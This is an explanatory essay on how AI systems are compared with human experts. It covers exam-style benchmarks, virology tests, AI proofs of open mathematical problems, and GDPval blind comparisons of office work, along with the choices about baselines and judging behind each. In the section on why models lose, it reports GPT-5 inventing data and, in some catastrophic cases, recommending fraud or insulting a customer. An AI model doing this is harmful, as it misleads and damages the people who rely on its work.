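# Whether AI systems perform at the level of domain experts, and what the answer means for claims about catastrophic risk and job loss

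## What it means to say that an AI system matches an expert

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) systems and human experts test how well a system does work that normally takes specialist training. Researchers have made these comparisons in medicine, law, biology, software and many other fields. Most of the systems tested are now large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. With additional software, they can also carry out tasks on a computer. Governments and AI companies use the results to judge whether a system could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. Economists and employers use them to estimate which jobs AI could take over.

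Reports of how AI systems compare with experts seem to conflict. When OpenAI released GPT‑5 in August 2025, it wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that the model "puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that using it felt like "talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). Yet in July 2026, when far stronger models were available, the Center for AI Safety reported in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that the best system it had tested on complete freelance projects, Anthropic's Fable 5, equalled the professional's work on only 15.8% of them.

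The two reports don't contradict each other, because they concern different work, scored in different ways. OpenAI's announcement also included a more modest result than its slogan suggested. GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases on an internal test of professional tasks from more than 40 occupations.

### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert is someone whose training, experience and demonstrated results put them among the competent practitioners of a field. A novice has little or no training in the field. Who counts as an expert can depend on whether we judge by credentials, experience or results.

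In some fields, the people regarded as experts mostly do perform better. Chess masters nearly always beat recreational players, and medical specialists diagnose disease more reliably than advanced students. But the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* notes that people whom colleagues name as experts are sometimes no better than novices at central tasks such as picking stocks or treating psychotherapy patients. *The Making of an Expert* (Ericsson, Prietula and Cokely, 2007) reserves the word for people who consistently outperform their peers and produce concrete results that can be measured in a laboratory. That standard is too high for most questions about AI, since an employer who might replace an accountant is comparing the AI system with an ordinary competent accountant.

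*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether experts' reputations predict their accuracy. In six workshops, 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity rated one another's expertise and then answered factual questions from their own fields. The ratings followed years of experience fairly closely, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, but did not significantly predict accuracy in any workshop. The groups were small, with 13 to 25 people answering five to ten questions each, so the study could have missed a moderate link. After discussion, people with higher ratings tended to be more accurate in five of the six workshops, though in one of those five the correlation was almost zero. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) found a similar pattern when participants forecast whether published findings would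 hold up when repeated. Their accuracy showed no detectable relation to education, publications or experience, but it correlated moderately with numeracy scores.

Credentials do predict accuracy in other settings. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) showed 481 German health professionals 30 photographs of chronic wounds and asked whether fluid had softened the surrounding tissue. Those with a relevant specialist qualification were right 85% of the time and those without it 73.2%. Years of work made no difference after adjusting for other factors. An image-classifying AI scored 90%, which was significantly better than those without the qualification but not significantly better than those with it. Whether the AI beat clinicians therefore depends on which clinicians it is compared with.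 Because there were only 30 photographs, the AI's score has a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%, so the study could have detected a difference between the AI and the specialists only if the true gap were large.

Studies of newer AI systems differ in whom they count as an expert. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, recruited people with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and required at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and two in Python programming. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asks for predictions of experimental results, 74.4% of the "expert-level" group held doctorates and 7.7% held only bachelor's degrees, though the researchers matched people to questions in their own area. *Xpertbench* (2026) requires the people who write and annotate its tasks to have academic or professional credentials and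 at least three years of practice, and to pass a qualifying examination. Few studies of AI use such an examination, though it is the criterion that Burgman and colleagues' results most clearly support.

### Answers, assignments, projects and jobs

People also have different amounts of work in mind when they say that a system matches an expert. The smallest is an answer to one question with a checkable solution. An assignment is a single piece of work, such as a memo or a spreadsheet, for which someone else has written the instructions and gathered the material. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI systems on assignments and reports a win-or-tie rate, the share of blind comparisons in which judges rate the AI's work as good as or better than the human's.

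A project runs from a client's brief to the finished files, so the natural test is whether the client would accept the work as delivered. The Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects behind the 15.8% figure, uses this kind of test. According to Scale Labs, reviewers compare the AI's files with the professional's and judge whether the AI's files meet the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

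A job is a continuing set of duties. The worker has to find out what needs doing, pick up context from colleagues and answer for mistakes, and much of this is hard to score even when people do it. Ericsson and colleagues observed that individual performance is difficult to measure in work that takes months or years and involves dozens of contributors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, made a partial attempt to measure how well AI systems do such work, using its own staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% on the rubrics, which are lists of criteria written in advance and marked as met or not met. This doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of the work, because a report that meets two-thirds of its criteria may still not be good enough to publish.

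A system that does well on small assignments will not necessarily do well on a large project. Suppose a project consists of 20 assignments and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, with nobody checking. It will get all 20 right in only about 36% of projects (0.95²⁰). Professionals also make mistakes, but they catch and fix many of them before delivery. Finding out whether an AI system does the same requires testing it on whole projects.

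### Five choices behind every comparison

Researchers who compare an AI system with experts have to decide which people to test, on which tasks and under what conditions, who judges the results, and which statistic summarizes them. Each of these choices can change the human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the AI system.

Changing only the conditions under which people are tested can reverse whether an AI system beats them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about pictures to 20 AI models and to people recruited mostly online. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they averaged 66.9%, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they averaged 81%, and only six models beat them. Studies of experts face the same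 problem, with higher stakes and greater expense. *ABC-Bench* allowed each biologist up to five hours per task, paid $200 for each completed task and prohibited AI help. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing machine-learning experiments, set its conditions more carefully. Its 24 experts were paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading on the topic before they began, and all of them used the same AI system to write their code.

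The same model can score very differently depending on its scaffold and on elicitation. A scaffold is the software, tools and instructions through which a model acts on a task, and elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting its best performance. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this is awkward, because it is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

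The choice of tasks matters so much because AI systems have uneven, or "jagged", abilities. They do well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often favour work that is easy to grade. Written questions are also a poor test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and struggle to put into words. The answer format can hide differences between systems too. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which OpenAI's o3 model and its older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct option. When the test's maker, SecureBio, required them to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

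Grading is simple when there is an answer key. For open-ended work, it matters how well trained the graders are, whether they know which work came from a machine, and how much they agree. Some studies save money by using an automated judge, an AI system that grades in place of a human expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) cites research in which automated judges gave higher marks to models from their own family.

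### One set of scores, several headlines

Whether an AI model matches experts can depend on the statistic used to compare them. In a hypothetical test taken by ten experts and an AI model, the model scores 60%. The experts average 40%, the best of them scores 70%, and all ten score 85% when they pool their answers as a panel.

| Headline | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| AI outscores the average expert | Yes, 60% against 40% |
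| AI outscores most experts | The figures do not settle it |
| AI outscores every expert | No, one scored 70% |
| AI outscores a panel of experts | No, the panel scored 85% |

The second headline is the most likely to mislead. If the other nine experts all scored around 37%, the model beat nine of the ten. But the average would also be 40% if one expert scored 70%, five scored 61% and four scored about 6%, and in that case six of the ten beat the model. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the mean.

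The panel could score 85% when no member scored above 70% because people know different things. If four of the ten know an answer and the other six scatter their guesses over several wrong options, the right answer wins the vote. Burgman and colleagues saw something similar with numerical estimates. In all but one workshop, the group's average after discussion was about as good as, or better than, the estimates of its most highly regarded member.

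Real studies differ on this point. *ABC-Bench* sets its expert baseline at the mean, while *TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt. If all ten invented experts had attempted every question, a baseline built from the best attempts would be 70% or higher, so the model's 60% would be above the experts' average but below that baseline. Either can be appropriate, depending on the question. The average suits an employer who would otherwise hire one ordinary practitioner, and the best person or the panel suits asking whether AI goes beyond what the most capable people can already do.

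A model's score needs the same care, because the model can attempt a task many times. *ABC-Bench* averages ten runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect both the mean and the maximum score to be informative in tests for dangerous abilities, where a single success may be enough to do harm.

### What reviews of human baselines have found

Many published comparisons omit the details readers need to make these distinctions. Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and more than a quarter gave a human score without the number of people who produced it. Only one paper stated a time limit. Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation, since the original studies may have been well run.

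*STREAM* tries to fix the problem for tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts, and their guidance on human baselines draws heavily on a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which identifies several basic faults. Samples are often too small to give a stable average. Some researchers save money by giving people a shorter version of the test, which makes the scores harder to compare. Developers claim results "above human average" without defining which humans they mean. The standard asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, how much time and which tools they had, what motivated them, and how uncertain the resulting score is. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why.

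Reed and colleagues then checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. This comparison is still imperfect, because the experts had a harder answer format than the model on the virology test. Leaving out the expert baseline had made the model look less capable than it was. A poor baseline can have the opposite effect, because experts who are rushed, badly equipped or indifferent will score low, making the model look more dangerous, or better able to replace workers, than it is.

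### Ordinary adults, and people working with AI

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, rather than with experts. They would test ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory, attention and social cognition, and report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each. This is a sensible way to measure how general a system is, and it would expose weaknesses that specialist exams don't cover, but it cannot establish expertise. A sample of a thousand adults may contain no virologist, so a system at the 99th percentile could still know less virology than every working virologist. Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they want tests of real workflows alongside their own.

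Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to evaluations that compare an AI system working alone with a human working alone. They argue that benchmarks steer research, and that benchmarks that reward beating people encourage developers to build replacements for them. They also argue that much AI use involves a person and a system working together, and that a system's solo score can be a bad guide to how well the team performs. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising a system's accuracy on its own could make the team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when a more complex system would be wrong. Someone can accept this point about measurement while rejecting the paper's view of where AI ought to go.

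Recruiting people to test every new model is slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers: cheap tests of the system alone for screening, simulated users while developers refine a design, and trials with real participants for systems close to release. They also accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need rigorous testing on their own.

Trials that compare people working with and without AI can measure uplift, which is how much the AI improves their results. A system that falls well short of experts when it works alone might still provide large uplift, bringing a novice most of the way to an expert's result, because the novice can do the physical work, apply common sense and try again after a failure.

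## Examinations and problems with checkable answers

The simplest way to compare a model with experts is to give both the same questions and count the right answers. To make the questions hard enough, organisers usually have specialists write them about their own field, have other specialists review them, and discard any that people outside the field can answer with a search engine.

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is an early example from 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that experts who held or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39%. Models have since reached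 or passed the human scores, and Scale Labs no longer counts GPQA as a strong signal of progress.

Developers often quote results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The checkers' 100% score can't serve as a human baseline, because the subset includes only questions they got right. A fair baseline needs experts who played no part in choosing the questions.

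### Virologists and the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has a more careful baseline. Each question describes a virology lab experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited them under double-blind conditions. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and 322 remained.

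SecureBio then gave virologists questions on methods they had named as their own areas of expertise. Nobody answered questions they had helped to write or review, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI helps novices, reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except an AI model or a colleague.

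| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (average, own specialties) | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, tested April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, released June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

The models' scores are for the whole test, but SecureBio calculated o3's 94% by comparing the model with each virologist on that virologist's own questions. By mid-2026 the best models had outperformed every expert who took part. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the same result for all four of its tests of biological knowledge. Some of these comparisons use very few questions, because experts often answer only part of a test. On World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, SecureBio found one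 expert whom GPT-5.5 did not outperform, but that person had answered only two questions.

The marking explains much of why professionals averaged only 22.1% in their own specialty. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker has to pick out all the true ones to score. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). At 87% per statement, the score rises to about 43%. So o3 could score twice as high as the virologists while being only nine percentage points better at judging a single statement. The images don't seem to have held the virologists back, because their average on the text-only questions was 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI company.

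The virologists also worked alone, while the answer key records what several experts agreed on. SecureBio thinks the models do well because they have absorbed advice scattered across papers, forums and patents, which lets them reproduce the consensus better than any one specialist can. But a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues, which the test forbade. The models therefore beat individual virologists on these questions, but a group that could confer might do much better. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how well groups of experts do on the test (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*).

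Models' and experts' scores were closer on two other tests from the same period, both about common laboratory protocols. According to AI Frontiers, o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, against an expert average of 79%, and o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench, against 38% for experts. Taken alone, these results would have suggested in early 2025 that models were approaching experts but had not overtaken them.

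In all of these tests, whoever wrote the question has already selected the relevant facts. A working virologist has to notice that something is wrong, decide which observations matter and find out whether the suggested remedy works. When SecureBio's own biologists worked with GPT-5.6 Sol in open-ended sessions, they found that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because of limits in its "judgement and perspective".

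### Humanity's Last Exam

When models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI set out to write a harder one, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains. Their test, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tried proposed questions on leading models and kept those that the models got wrong, according to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Expert reviewers then checked the remaining questions. The answers are short, so an automated judge can compare them with the answer key.

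The best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the use of tools. The early score was low partly because the organisers had picked questions that models of that generation got wrong. Neither the tools nor the choice of questions makes the later score much less significant, because specialists wrote the questions to be as hard as they could make them.

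Phan and colleagues give no human baseline, so the score can't be compared with human performance. No individual could provide a sensible baseline for a test that runs from mathematics to the humanities. Fable 5.2 almost certainly knows more across the whole range than any one person does. Finding out whether it matches the specialists in each subject would take something like the virology baseline, with new experts in every field. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

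The answer key may also contain errors. When auditors had experts check the questions, the experts disagreed with the key on an estimated 15.4% of them. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was between 18% and 25%. Phan and colleagues reply that other well-known benchmarks show similar levels of disagreement, and an expert who disagrees with the key may be the one who is wrong. If every disputed answer is an error, however, a perfect test-taker would score about 85%, and Fable 5.2's 74.2% would amount to roughly 88% of the sound questions. The faulty key would then make the model look worse than it is. SecureBio has met the same problem in virology, where models consistently give different answers from the experts on a few questions. It has begun to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

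Humanity's Last Exam now has an official refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. This score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.2's, since both the model and the questions differ, but it shows that high scores don't depend on the flawed part of the original set.

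Contamination is a more serious worry because it makes a model look better than it is. If a test's questions and answers are in a model's training data, the model can recall the answers instead of working them out. A few novices in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. A model that can search the web during a test might also find such posts.

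Test makers and developers have several defences against inflated scores. Humanity's Last Exam kept back a private set of questions, so a model that does much better on the public ones comes under suspicion. It also used search-equipped models to find and remove questions that a web search could answer and, according to Scale Labs, replaced some of them with questions from a reserve pool. Developers can filter test questions out of their training data, as Reflection did for Beam. None of these defences is completely reliable. For example, a filter may miss a paraphrased question.

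### Problems that experts had not solved

In 2026 AI systems went beyond experts' own results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Leaked answers can't explain success on a problem that nobody has solved. AI systems also came close to the maximum score on one of the hardest mathematics examinations that year. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems.

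A model can get a short numerical answer right through faulty reasoning, but a proof fails if any essential step is wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, notes that it is hard to establish whether such arguments are correct without expert review.

The unit distance problem shows how that review can work. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, with an exponent that falls towards 1 as *n* increases. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any such δ contradicts the conjecture, however small it is. According to noze's *Ten mathematical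 results with a Lean certificate*, the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians who assessed the result, said he would have accepted it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, "without any hesitation", The Decoder reported. The proof used existing tools, but Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician". The mathematician Thomas Bloom stressed how much people had done afterwards to digest and improve the proof.

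In September another proof by an internal OpenAI model settled one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. The model proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. Scientific American explains that the equations sometimes "blow up", meaning they give the fluid an infinite speed at some point. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which software confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

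In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a working assumption in theoretical computer science, again with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values meets a list of conditions, each on three variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, and the hypothesis stated that the running time of any method must grow exponentially with *n*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) and reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many other hardness results relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support.

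Checking a proof in Lean greatly reduces the work left for people, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. When OpenAI released ten more results in mathematics and computer science in the summer of 2026, noze pointed out that a reader checking this had to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages of argument.

Those ten results also give little information about the failure rate. OpenAI chose problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each solution at less than $2,000. It didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a post of August 2026. Some famous problems may also be easier than they look. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts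 and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had probably made less progress on the unit distance conjecture because they believed it was true. Neglect is a weaker explanation for Navier–Stokes, which had a large prize and was being actively researched.

That research led to a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using a particular method to attack a related one. OpenAI denied this. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company began its effort on 1 September, a week before it announced the proof. The dispute affects what the proof shows about AI as a researcher, though not whether the theorem is true, because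 choosing a promising line of attack is a large part of a mathematician's skill. In all three cases, people had stated the problem precisely long before the AI began. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can solve well-posed problems that defeated experts, but much weaker evidence that it can judge which problems are worth posing or whether a half-finished idea deserves another year of work.

### Why cheap checking helps

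In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right at almost no cost. Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. For Beam, Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. At ten minutes each, a specialist would need more than 8,000 working years to mark them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that performance kept improving as the company put more computing power into this stage, with no sign of levelling off.

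Checking also helps after a model is trained. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), and a proof checker will identify it. One good legal strategy among 500 drafts would be far less useful, because a lawyer would have to read them all and might not recognise the best.

Testers benefit in the same way. SecureBio can run a model on its virology questions ten times or more and estimate the model's score to within a fraction of a percentage point, while collecting a single expert's answers takes hours of paid time. Examinations therefore give developers quick, frequent feedback on whether a change to a model has helped.

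This largely explains why AI is so strong in mathematics and programming, but not why models outscore virologists on written questions about what went wrong in a failed virus culture, since no program can examine the culture and confirm the answer. SecureBio's account, that the models draw on the written experience of a whole field, fits this case better. It also suggests that the advantage would shrink in work that depends on facts nobody has written down, such as what a particular client wants or what happened in the laboratory last week.

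## Blind comparisons of single assignments

Most professional work has no single correct answer. Two accountants can present the same figures differently and both produce a good report. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, therefore uses blind comparisons by other professionals to evaluate a wide range of office work.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. It draws them from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, taking the occupations with the largest total wages in each sector and leaving out those in which less than 60% of the work is digital.

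People from those occupations wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable that serves as the human baseline. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation from a price list while following World Health Organization standards. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation.

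The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, but a few very long ones raise that figure. OpenAI estimates that half of the public tasks take five hours or less. The data company Snorkel AI later made its own estimates for the same tasks, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that the median of those estimates is 2.34 hours.

A judge from the relevant occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the paper's results, OpenAI ran each model three times on every public task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of nearly 2,000 judgements per model.

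The judges could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style, so a judge's bias for or against AI could have affected the comparisons.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, won or tied about 12% of its comparisons with professionals. GPT-5 won or tied about 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, won or tied 47.6%. GPT-5's result is well below the "roughly half" that OpenAI had reported for its internal test a month earlier, so the two figures shouldn't be treated as the same measurement.

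*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reported that the top score by February 2026 was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5.5, which suggests that gaps of two or three points mean little.

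OpenAI did not report a new win-or-tie rate with its next major launches. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave a rating from an outside company's version of GDPval, which mainly compares models with one another. In September, the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this omission odd because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

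OpenAI reported that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) describes as a test of long professional workflows, marked against hidden reference outputs. That score doesn't show whether Astra beats professionals more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### "Better" and "as good or better"

A win-or-tie rate combines wins and ties, which may matter differently to an employer. Brand and Burnham report them separately for two versions of GPT-5.2, and the other rows can be calculated from those figures.

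| Result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AI's work better | 50% | 60% |
| Tie | 21% | 14% |
| Professional's work better | 29% | 26% |
| AI's work as good or better | 71% | 74% |
| AI's work better, leaving out ties | 63% | 70% |
| Professional's work as good or better | 50% | 40% |

It is accurate to describe GPT-5.2 as "as good as or better than professionals 71% of the time", "better half the time" or "better in 63% of the comparisons that had a winner". The professional's work was also at least as good as GPT-5.2's half the time. The choice of figure affects how much progress there seems to be. The Pro version is three points ahead on the win-or-tie rate but ten points ahead on outright wins.

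Counting ties also raises the parity rate above 50%. If two equally good professionals compete and 21% of their comparisons are ties, each wins half of the remaining 79%, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. The "50% parity line" in OpenAI's conference poster on *GDPval* is therefore too low for a rate that includes ties. GPT-5.2 is still well above the higher threshold, but Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, was further from parity than it appeared.

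Each task compares the model's deliverable with one person's, so a 71% rate doesn't mean that the model outperforms 71% of people in the occupation.

### Why models lose

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the judges' written reasons for preferring the human's work. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently omitted promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

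To find out how serious the failures were, OpenAI gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts in the same occupations. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, roughly 3% of all ratings, were for failures such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new rater thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

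As GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, these figures imply that roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and about 2%, or one in 55, were catastrophic. That rate would be tolerable for slide decks that someone reviews anyway, but not for unchecked medical advice. GPT-5 is an old model by now, and its rate may be a poor guide to current ones. Still, a win-or-tie rate isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a system, because a model that narrowly loses 15% of its comparisons would score the same as one that loses 15% through dangerous mistakes. OpenAI also didn't have the professionals' losing work rated for severity, so we can't tell how often people made equally bad mistakes.

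### How far judges agree, and what sways them

Human judges agreed with one another 71% of the time. This measure counts a matching verdict as full agreement, a tie called by only one judge as half, and opposite winners as none. Judges who picked winners by coin toss would score 50%, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Noise in the judging tends to pull scores towards the middle, which makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

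OpenAI also trained an automated judge based on GPT-5. It agreed with human judges 66% of the time, not far below the rate at which human judges agreed with each other. It did worse on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits the known tendency of automated judges to favour models from their own family. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, some because they required internet access. OpenAI still recommends using human judges.

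There is good evidence that appearance influences the human judges. Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 overall even though GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude was especially strong on visual elements such as document formatting and slide layout. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 45% to 48% of comparisons when the deliverable was a PDF, spreadsheet or slide deck, but only 14% when it was plain text, compared with 22% for GPT-5. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

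OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5's instructions is more direct. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares. OpenAI told the model to convert its documents to images, look at them and fix any faults. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. OpenAI also told GPT-5 to check its content, so better formatting may not explain all of the rise in win rate.

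Judges can reasonably consider appearance, because a client who pays for a presentation wants it to look professional. But they may notice polish more easily than a faulty assumption in a spreadsheet. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about what OpenAI does to get judges to think like paying customers instead of reacting to appearance.

### Rankings of models against one another

Because professional judges are expensive, Artificial Analysis uses AI judges for the 220 public tasks. Its version, GDPval-AA, compares models' work in blind pairs and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains that a higher rating means judges prefer a model's work more often, and that the scale has no fixed maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November 2026, with 1,866 points. On the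 usual Elo scale, it should win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating Artificial Analysis fixes at 1,600.

Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful, so if Artificial Analysis added 500 points to every model's rating, the predictions would be the same. The original GDPval-AA included no human work, as Brand and Burnham point out, so its ratings would have looked the same whether the top model was far better than professionals or far worse.

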